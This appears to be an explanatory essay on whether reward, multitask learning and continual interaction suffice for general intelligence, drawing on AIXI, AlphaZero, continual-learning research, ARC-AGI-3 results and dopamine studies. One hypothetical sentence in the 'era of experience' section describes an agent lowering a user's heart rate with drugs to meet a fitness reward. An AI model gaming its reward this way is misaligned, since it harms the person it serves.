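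$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The sum on the right adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce everything the agent has received so far and predict one particular future. AIXI multiplies this sum by the total reward in that future. The other sums average over what might happen, and each "max" picks the best action at that point, up to a final step *m*.

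Suppose pressing a button has produced a reward ten times. A 20-bit program predicts that it always will, and a 30-bit program predicts that the rewards stop after ten. If these are the only two programs that fit, the shorter one has $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times the weight, and AIXI assigns a 99.9% probability to another reward.

AIXI's generality comes from considering every computable environment rather than from its rule for maximising reward. If we replace the programs that represent those environments with a single one containing the rules of chess and a fixed opponent, the same rule produces a player that is perfect against that opponent but can do nothing else. AIXI also learns about the world by discarding programs that predict wrongly, and it uses rewards mainly to choose between actions. In this respect, it is closer to LeCun's planner than to GRPO.

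Nobody can build AIXI, because its formula can't be computed. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and no general procedure can identify them all. Approximations have to limit the programs they consider, which also limits their generality. Aslanides, for example, demonstrated such agents in small grid worlds. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a bad enough language, AIXI may never explore.

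### Objections to the hypothesis

Herbert Roitblat argued in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless. In his view, Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and just repeat that the abilities we observe are consistent with reward maximisation. This is a fair criticism of the squirrel example. If squirrels bluff, we can say it helps them eat, and if they don't, we can say it wasn't worth the effort.

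Bacteria are a harder case for the hypothesis. They live in the same natural world and have reproduced for billions of years without language. Silver and colleagues could reply that bacteria lack the machinery to do better, since their theory allows for agents with limited capacity. But then the learner's design matters as well as the reward.

The conjecture about learning is easier to test, because researchers can train an agent on one simple reward and look for abilities that nobody rewarded directly. Silver and colleagues cite robots that were rewarded only for successful grips but also learned to separate objects, change their grip and follow moving things. This is evidence for the mechanism, though on a very small scale.

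The argument depends heavily on the environment, as AIXI also suggests. Silver and colleagues describe the natural world as a continuous stream of varied problems that aren't divided into separate tasks. Because the problems are varied, their agent would still do multitask learning in the broad sense that also covers pretraining on text.

"Reward is enough" also allows the environment to contain teachers, tools and libraries. An agent that uses a library to find out where pebbles collect is learning from human text. The paper accepts that some knowledge has to come before experience, since a newborn gazelle may have to flee from a lion before it can learn how. Evolution gives the gazelle this knowledge, and designers can build prior knowledge into a machine. The claim that reward is enough therefore doesn't have to mean starting from nothing, although people often read it that way.

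In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) object to using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues think one number can represent a mixture of goals, and they treat methods that track several goals separately as solutions to special cases.

Suppose a delivery robot can be reckless, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for safety; timid, scoring 0 and 10; or balanced, scoring 4 and 4. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the balanced style earns 4 whatever the weights, but the better of the two extremes earns at least 5, so the balanced style never wins. It does win if the reward is the lower of the two scores, because the three styles then earn 0, 0 and 4. A single number can therefore express a preference for balance, but the designer has to find the right formula and may have to retrain the robot if priorities change. Keeping the goals separate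 can avoid that.

Some goals are impossible to express with a simple reward of any kind. In lecture slides called *Reward 2022* (2022), Precup sets the hypothesis beside an older one, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved in 2021 that this fails for some goals if the reward depends only on the current situation and action. Imagine a robot that repeatedly passes two junctions and should turn the same way at both, whether left or right. Let $L_1$ and $R_1$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ those at the second. The two acceptable patterns and the two unacceptable ones earn the same total:

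$$(L_1+L_2)+(R_1+R_2)=(L_1+R_2)+(R_1+L_2)$$

So the acceptable patterns can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. This limit applies to rewards without memory, and it disappears if the reward can also depend on the robot's previous turn. The definition that Silver and colleagues use lets the environment take the whole history into account.

Alexander raises a different challenge in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*. An AGI should be able to do whatever people can do, including designing RL agents. If people are good at designing them but RL can't teach that skill, then reward is not enough for at least one human ability. If people aren't good at it, they can't build the powerful agent that the hypothesis requires.

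Alexander proposes an environment that might teach this skill. The agent uses a fixed number of keystrokes to write the code for a child agent, and its reward is the quality of the child. The fixed number prevents it from producing simple children for quick rewards. But the environment needs a way to measure quality. The best-known candidate, from Shane Legg and Hutter, can't be computed either. It averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

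A narrower measure, such as the child's score on a set of games, may be enough to make progress. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues published an RL rule that a program had discovered from the experience of many agents. The rule outperformed the existing hand-designed rules on Atari games. People still designed the discovery process, but the result suggests that the design of learning algorithms can be improved automatically.

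Alexander also rejects the idea that evolution was a case of RL. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward, but Alexander doubts that any single number captures fitness. A mutation that makes animals more fertile but less tolerant of heat could look beneficial for many generations, until a heat wave kills all their descendants.

Researchers at DeepMind had doubts too. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind* (2022), Raia Hadsell, then its director of robotics, said it was difficult to design a reward that would lead to AGI. Legg, a co-founder, suspected that RL would have to be combined with other learning algorithms. Even Precup, who co-wrote the paper, doubted that reward alone was enough, though she thought it could be a crucial ingredient.

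### What games showed

AlphaZero is the hypothesis's best example. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, and found it hard to combine their solutions. AlphaZero learned all these parts together, with the result of each game as its only reward. It also learned parts that nobody had defined well, such as the balance between influence and territory. It reached superhuman play without using human games, and the same method then mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi.

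AlphaZero's success depended on several features of board games that are absent when a robot learns to repair an engine. AlphaZero's designers gave it the exact rules, so it could search ahead knowing what position each move would produce. It could play tens of millions of games quickly and safely, and each game ended in a clear win, loss or draw. Self-play also gave it an opponent of its own strength, so it won some games from the beginning.

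Later programs managed without some of them. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves well enough to plan, without being given the rules. AlphaStar, which reached the level of top professionals at StarCraft II, had to handle hidden information and a huge number of possible actions, but its training began with imitating human games. None of these programs could do anything outside the games it trained on.

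Silver and Sutton acknowledged this limit in 2025, writing that RL agents had mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward but had not carried that success over to open-ended problems in the real world. In their account, developers turned to human data because it offered much greater breadth, but they lost the ability of systems like AlphaZero to discover knowledge for themselves.

### The case for experience

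Silver and Sutton want to recover that ability without giving up the breadth. They argue that developers have used, or will soon have used, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that those data don't contain discoveries nobody has made. A model that had learned only from experts of 1,000 years ago might explain physical events in religious terms, and imitating those experts better wouldn't correct it. People moved beyond such explanations by testing their ideas against the world.

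The other limit comes from human judges. If an expert scores an agent's proposals before anyone has tried them, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure the effects of the agent's actions. For example, people can taste a cake and report whether they liked it, which is better evidence than a cook's opinion of the recipe. A teaching agent could use exam results, and an agent that designs materials could use measured strength.

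"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that an agent devoted to a single measurement would make a poor general assistant. It suggests training a second network to choose and combine measurements according to what the user wants, and adjusting that network when the user is dissatisfied. If somebody asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. But an agent could still lower a person's resting heart rate with drugs, so human judgment is still needed.

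Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people over many years. It then used RL to generate about 100 million more, while a proof checker verified each step. In 2024, with the help of a separate geometry system, it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can take a system well beyond its examples, but weaker evidence that a system can do without them. People supplied the first proofs, and a language model translated a large collection of human problems into formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. AlphaProof also had a checker that judged every attempt quickly and reliably, which most real tasks lack. Silver and Sutton say that a small amount of human data may make a large amount of autonomous learning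 possible. Their argument supports RL as the main source of further progress, but not the stronger claim that RL is enough on its own.

### The cost of starting from nothing

The most serious practical objection to RL alone is how little a reward tells the learner. If an episode ends in success with probability *p* and in failure otherwise, the result carries, on average,

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

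bits of information. This is never more than one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and it is close to zero when the learner nearly always fails.

In text prediction, the model gets a training signal from every token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, seeing that token provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens gets 15.6 bits from each one. A good model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight still gets 3 bits.

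| What the learner receives | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| One result, when it succeeds half the time | 1 |
| One result, when it succeeds once in 100 attempts | 0.08 |
| One result, when it succeeds once in a million attempts | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 tokens of text, for an untrained model | 15,600 |
| 1,000 tokens of text, for a good model | 3,000 |

In 2016, LeCun gave similar figures in his cake analogy. Reinforcement learning, the cherry, provides a few bits of information for some of the attempts. Supervised learning, the icing, provides 10 to 10,000 bits per example. Predicting the data itself, such as the missing parts of a video, is the cake and provides millions of bits per example.

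A learner that starts from nothing also has to find its first success by chance, which is the most extreme form of the base-model barrier. A model that picks each token at random from 50,000 would write a particular eight-token sentence about once in 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote only about 5.3 million answers during training, and it could learn from them because its base model already got some right.

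A small amount of information can still be valuable. The marks for right and wrong answers in R1-Zero's training carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each is about 5.5 terabytes, some eight million times as much. Yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold during this later training. Many of the bits in text concern details such as which synonym an author chose, while a reward concerns exactly what the developer wants. The calculation therefore gives a strong reason not to start with reward, but no reason to avoid adding it later.

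AlphaZero started from random play, but it doesn't contradict the calculation, because it learned from more than the results of its games. Its chess version played about 44 million training games. Each result was a win, a loss or a draw, which carries at most 1.6 bits, so all the results together came to less than nine megabytes. AlphaZero also searched ahead, which gave it a detailed target for every move. That search used the exact rules of the game, which a learner in an unfamiliar world doesn't have.

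Silver and colleagues anticipated the complaint that rewards carry too little information, and replied that an RL agent can use other signals as well. It can learn by estimating future reward at every step, predicting its next observations or watching other agents. This reply makes general RL agents more plausible. But such an agent may get most of its knowledge from prediction, as LeCun recommends. If so, the remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call the whole system RL.

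### Ineffable Intelligence and OaK

Two new companies are trying to build general systems that learn mainly from experience. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He considers language models fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* quotes his goal as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". World models are central to the company's plan.

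In April 2026, the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, without an established commercial product (Exame, *Quem é David Silver*, 2026). It will train on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, June 2026). By September, four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues had joined, including Oh, who will run RL (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Investors and leading researchers take the idea seriously, but the company has not yet shown results that would test it.

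Sutton has described his own design in more detail. OaK stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the door until you reach it". In the abstract of his talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton lists three special features. Every part of the agent keeps learning, every weight has its own learning speed, which the agent also learns, and the agent continually creates new abstractions in five steps:

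1. It constructs a feature of its situation, such as "the battery is full".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it follows the option.
5. It uses that model to plan.

A household robot could then plan in large steps, such as recharging and going to the kitchen, instead of individual turns of its wheels. An OaK agent would invent many of its own tasks, so it would do multitask learning without a designer having to list the tasks.

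Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left the company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. So far, they have tested parts of the design, but the complete agent remains a plan. Sutton and colleagues published one component, continual backpropagation, in *Nature*. It keeps adding new random units to a network so that the network can go on learning. Oak Lab's first research post compares a method called NetworkIDBD with standard training.

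Its founders are open about this. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says they hope to achieve much better continual learning within a couple of years. They also want a model with a trillion weights to run on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

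Sutton says in the same interview that the field has essentially no examples of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. MuZero and V-JEPA 2 both do this to some extent, so Javed's narrower claim that the field lacks systems that plan with abstractions they discovered themselves is more accurate.

Even Oak Lab's founders don't insist on starting from nothing. Sutton sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, and he expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copy go on learning. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, although he thinks developers would have to train a new base model with Oak Lab's methods. He and Sutton object that the weights of today's models stop changing when people start to use them. Their reason, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is far too complex for any agent to learn everything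 it needs in advance.

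## Must a general intelligence keep learning from interaction after training?

The big world hypothesis is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment (Javed and Sutton's 2024 version, quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). An agent that small can't store the best action for every situation, however much data it gets, so it has to approximate. Sutton argues that it should keep changing the approximation to suit whatever part of the world it is in.

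Suppose an agent walks back and forth between two valleys. It has to estimate a quantity that is always 0 in one valley and 10 in the other, but it can store only one number. The best fixed estimate is 5, which gives a squared error of 25 everywhere. An agent that instead halves its error at each step has squared errors of 100, 25, 6.25 and so on after each crossing, which add up to about 133. If it spends 100 steps in each valley, its average squared error is about 1.3. Continual learning helps this agent even though neither valley changes.

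An agent that could store both numbers and tell the valleys apart could learn the numbers once and then stop learning. So the hypothesis holds only if the world stays too big for agents even as their capacity grows.

### Will the world stay too big?

Javed and Sutton think a general intelligence must keep learning after training, mainly because the world contains many other agents and is therefore more complex than any one of them. More computing power allows larger simulators, but it also makes the world they must simulate more complex. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also sets out the opposing view, that some underlying function generates reality and that large models trained on ever more tasks will converge on it. On that view, an agent trained inside such a model could act in the real world without further learning.

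The two views predict different returns to size. According to *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), each tenfold increase in an agent's capacity should cut its shortfall by about the same factor in a big world. If the first increase halves the shortfall, the next halves it again. In the usual continual-learning benchmarks, extra capacity soon stops helping, so those benchmarks are small worlds. The prediction error of language models has fallen roughly as steadily as it would in a big world. This is some evidence that text is still big relative to the models, but it only shows that more capacity is useful, which is as much a reason to build larger models as to keep training them.

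Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, tried to define an agent's capacity limit so that growth couldn't remove it. They treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbours. In this setup, the environment always has more capacity than the agent. They conclude that any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

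That conclusion depends on the agent's goal. In the experiments, the agent's score is how much continued learning reduces its prediction error, compared with a copy that has stopped learning, so a frozen agent scores zero by construction. An agent with a more ordinary goal, such as running a warehouse, might lose a lot or very little if it stopped learning, and the mathematics doesn't determine which.

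### Simulators and synthetic data

Sutton argues that developers can't avoid the problem by generating more training data. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says any program written to produce synthetic data will describe a small world and get details wrong, such as the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking.

Javed objects that training an agent on synthetic data requires somebody to know already what the agent needs to learn. A drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, can instead produce its own data by flying and listening. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that their engineers had repeatedly compared the simulator with real roads and corrected it. He also wants agents to plan with simulators, but ones that the agents have learned and can correct on their own.

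This is a convincing argument that someone has to keep checking a simulation against the world, but in the self-driving case engineers did the checking and the cars still drove. Whether the deployed system has to do the checking itself depends on how many tasks need it and how quickly conditions change. A company can afford engineers to do it for driving, but not for every household's kitchen.

### Learning with frozen weights

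Javed acknowledges some exceptions to Sutton's complaint that a released model's "weights never change." The company Cursor retrains its code-completion model on its users' data, but it pools the data from thousands of them, so no user can teach their own copy something specific.

The usual reply is that models do learn after training, through in-context learning, notes they write for themselves and searches of stored documents. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out the argument that good enough versions of these methods may serve any practical purpose, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

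Weights and notes differ a good deal in practice, but in principle it doesn't matter where an agent stores what it learns. The agent in the valleys could write its estimate in a notebook, follow the fixed rule "move halfway towards what you observe", and behave exactly like an agent that kept the same number in a weight.

Context windows differ from weights most plainly in capacity. Someone who reads for 2,000 working hours a year at 250 words a minute takes in 30 million words, or about 40 million tokens, which would fill a million-token context window 40 times. A model also needs more computation for each new token as the window fills. Files on a disk have no such limit and last indefinitely, but the model must detect that it needs a particular note, find it and read it again each time, whereas knowledge in the weights affects every answer without a search.

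It is harder to say whether a frozen model can form new concepts. Its features are fixed, so it has to express any new idea by combining them. This can fail, as Kwon and colleagues showed by proving that a simplified transformer could never use a direction absent from its training. But a large language model has so many features that combining them may be enough for most purposes. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. With its weights unchanged, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

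Models sometimes generalise better from information in their context than from weight updates on the same information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues tested this with invented facts that used nonsense words, so that pretraining couldn't help. A model that had the facts in its context was generally better at drawing simple consequences, such as reversing a comparison, than one fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning improved when the researchers first had a model work out consequences in context and then added these to the training data.

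Weight updates did better on abstract puzzles. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Ekin Akyürek and colleagues made variations of the few worked examples that came with each puzzle and briefly trained a small set of extra weights on them before the model answered. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples, this raised accuracy as much as sixfold, and a model with 8 billion weights reached 53%. On a collection of hard language tasks with ten examples each, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. The updates were discarded after each task, so they avoided the main difficulty of lasting updates.

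### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on something new can undo earlier learning. For example, a model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ might learn to output 1 for the input (1, 0), with weights (1, 0). If it is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 1), where it currently outputs 1, ordinary training raises both weights equally until they reach (2, 1). The model is now correct on the new input, but it outputs 2 instead of 1 for the old one.

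The model forgot the old example because the error on the new one contains no information about it. The model had enough capacity for both, since the weights (1, 2) would have satisfied them. Pretraining avoids the problem by mixing all kinds of examples together. A deployed system gets its experience in sequence, perhaps a month of tax returns and then a month of contracts. Replaying old examples alongside the new ones helps, but it requires storing them and paying for the extra training.

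Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes to cure it with the separate learning speed, or step size, that OaK gives each weight. If $w_1$ had a tiny step size in the example above, training would change $w_2$ almost exclusively, and the weights would end up close to (1, 2). Learning which weights to protect is the hard part in a network with billions of them.

### Loss of plasticity

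A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet picture collection. The network had 600 training pictures per category and kept its hidden weights from one task to the next. The researchers tested it only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks couldn't lower its score. Accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no useful hidden layers.

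In another experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 categories of pictures, five at a time, and could still train on all the earlier pictures. At first, its earlier training helped. By the end, it was about five percentage points less accurate than a new network trained from scratch on all 100 categories.

Several things go wrong inside such networks. Many hidden units output zero whenever their input is negative, so a unit whose input becomes negative for every example gets no training signal and never recovers. Some weights grow so large that normal updates hardly affect them, and different units come to compute nearly the same thing. A new network starts with small, random weights, and long training makes them less varied.

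Continual backpropagation puts some of it back. For each hidden unit *i*, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much the unit contributes:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ are the weights that carry this output to the next layer, and *η* sets how slowly the average changes. A unit whose output is usually about 0.5 has a score of 0.01 if its outgoing weights add up to 0.02, and a score of 1 if they add up to 2. Occasionally the algorithm picks a unit with a very low score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output until training changes them. The algorithm also protects new units for a period, because they would otherwise be replaced next. In the 100-category experiment, it replaced about one unit per 200 updates in a layer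 of 512.

Networks trained with continual backpropagation kept their ability to learn throughout the long series of tasks. A simpler remedy, shrinking all the weights slightly and adding a little noise, also helped a lot. These networks were tiny compared with language models, which start with far more spare units and are seldom trained on 2,000 unrelated tasks in a row. We therefore can't infer from the 12-point loss how fast a large model would deteriorate. Continual backpropagation also doesn't prevent forgetting by itself.

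### Updating large models

Researchers have since made progress on reducing forgetting in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which it uses for any given word. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots it used unusually heavily for those facts. Its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning that taught it the new facts equally well.

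*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, uses RL to train a model to write its own study notes. The model reads a passage, writes out implications and fine-tunes itself on them, and the reward depends on how well it answers questions without the passage. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training on its notes. However, the model still forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones.

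In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (early 2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues turn in-context learning into weight changes using two copies of one model. The teacher copy is given a demonstration of the new skill in its context. The student copy answers without the demonstration and is trained to match the teacher's predictions on those answers, a method called on-policy distillation. The model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones. As in Hoy and colleagues' RL runs, training on the model's own answers seems to have limited the forgetting.

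A handful of skills is still far from a career's worth of experience. Companies also have reasons unrelated to algorithms for freezing a model's weights. A model that changes every day needs new safety tests every day, malicious users could train it to behave badly, and separate weights for each customer cost more to run. That few products keep learning after training is therefore weak evidence about whether it can be done.

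### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as a set of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. The player knows which actions are available, but has to find out what they do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The foundation keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them (ARC Prize, 2026).

If the typical successful human finishes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the level scores $(h/a)^2$, capped at 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, reasoning steps that don't affect the game aren't counted, so the test measures how much a system learns from each interaction, not how much it reasons.

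Humans can solve all the games, but not reliably. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. At least two people beat each game, but only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games reached the end. The human standard for each level also counts only the people who finished it, so a score of 100% is well above what an average person would get.

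When the test came out, no leading model scored even 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. OpenAI then noticed that the standard test threw away its models' reasoning after every action. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised older material when it ran out of room. That took it to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation now reports both kinds of result. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for December, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

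| Model | Month (2026) | Standard test, with the model's own notes | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |

With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a route planner for a maze game, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened. The shorthand and the planner are new abstractions, though it built them from familiar parts such as coordinates and turn counters.

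Developers don't retrain these models between moves, so everything a model learned about a game had to be stored in its notes or its saved reasoning. This is strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar task from interaction without changing its weights. But this learning depended on memory, and GPT-6 Astra lost more than a third of its score when it could keep only its notes.

The same test supports the weaker claim that a general system has to adapt through interaction, because a system can't work out what an unlabelled button does just by thinking. Preparation by others doesn't replace exploration either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game with software that people had written for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same kind of help. Similar unknowns exist outside these games, such as a new employer's undocumented software or a customer who hasn't said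 what they want.

Earlier training may explain part of the rise in scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. When one of the private games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, in which case some of the learning took place in the weights before the test.

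The games are also short and predictable, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. A model can keep a whole game in its notes, but not a year of work in an unfamiliar profession, and Sutton and Javed's argument for changing the weights is strongest for work like that. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, and they take two or three years to learn to do it by watching their feet. An informative experiment would give two copies of a model the same long job and let both write notes, but let only one train on its experience.

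Even if the second copy won clearly, it might not need the weight updates after every step that Sutton wants. Developers already release new models every few months, and they can train them on what earlier models did at work. A system could keep notes during the day and train on them overnight, or wait for the next release. How long it can wait depends on how quickly its notes become too large to use.

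## What do humans and other animals show about the three ingredients?

Humans are the only undisputed case of general intelligence. They learn thousands of tasks with one brain, act from birth and respond to rewards, so people who think all three ingredients are necessary cite humans as evidence. So do people who think a learner can get most of what it needs by watching and copying.

Human development shows that the three ingredients together can produce general intelligence, but not that they are the only way to produce it. The same would be true of an AI system that combined all three. Cases where an ingredient is missing are more informative. If someone who has hardly ever handled an object grows up with ordinary intelligence, then handling objects isn't necessary. When an animal deprived of an ingredient fails a test, the cause is less clear, because the deprivation may have removed something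 else as well.

### Dopamine and reward prediction

The best biological evidence for RL comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever for a drop of juice when a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come.

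A neuron that registered pleasure would fire at the juice every time. The recordings instead match a quantity from temporal difference learning, an algorithm that Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed in the 1980s. The algorithm keeps an estimate $V(t)$ of the reward still to come and computes an error at every step:

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the juice is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 1, the errors are:

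| Event | Reward now | Reward expected next | Reward expected before | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The light produces an error even after training because the monkey can't tell when it will come on. Learning means moving each estimate by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is one half, the expectation of juice rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the error halves each time.

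The theory also explains a result called blocking. A rat that already knows that a light means food learns nothing about a sound later played with the light, because the food doesn't surprise it. If dopamine carries the prediction error, then artificially activating the dopamine neurons should make the rat learn about the sound. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts that Steinberg and colleagues tried this and it worked, which shows that the dopamine signal can cause learning.

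Researchers have repeated the basic finding many times in several species, but Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original account "probably too simple" in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*. Some dopamine neurons follow movement or other variables instead of reward. Others respond when an animal gets a different reward of the same value, which should produce no error under the original account. Dudhabhate and Costa think the hardest cases are those in which dopamine supports learning without any reward. One proposal is that dopamine signals errors in predicting all sorts of events, including rewards. If that is right, part of the brain's most famous RL signal is closer to the prediction that LeCun favours.

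The brain may also have a second teaching signal. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes dopamine activity in another part of the mouse brain that strengthens whatever action the animal usually takes after a sound, whether or not that action is valuable. This signal can't produce reward-guided learning by itself, but it helps strengthen habits that the reward signal has established.

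Researchers even dispute how much animals learn from each reward. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 trials to learn, while those that waited ten minutes needed about nine, so both groups took about the same total time. Standard models predict that more pairings in an hour will produce more learning, but here the extra pairings added nothing. By contrast, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) reports experiments in which dopamine did follow the classic rule, once the researchers accounted for what the animals believed about the task.

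Mice have roughly the same machinery for learning from reward as people do, so that machinery can't on its own explain why people can do mathematics. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, suspects that humans use RL mainly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. He offers this as an impression rather than an experimental result in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025).

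### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on whether an animal has to act in order to learn. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk around, while the other sat in a basket that a mechanism moved to match the first kitten's movements. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

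Held and Hein then put each kitten between a shallow drop and one that looked deep, with glass over both for safety. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive ones chose either side about equally often. Neither kitten in a pair earned any reward in the carousel, so the result is evidence for interaction but not for RL.

Perhaps the passive kittens could see the drop but had learned not to move in response to what they saw. A 1970 follow-up tested this by giving each kitten active experience with one eye and passive experience with the other. The kittens passed with the active eye and failed with the other.

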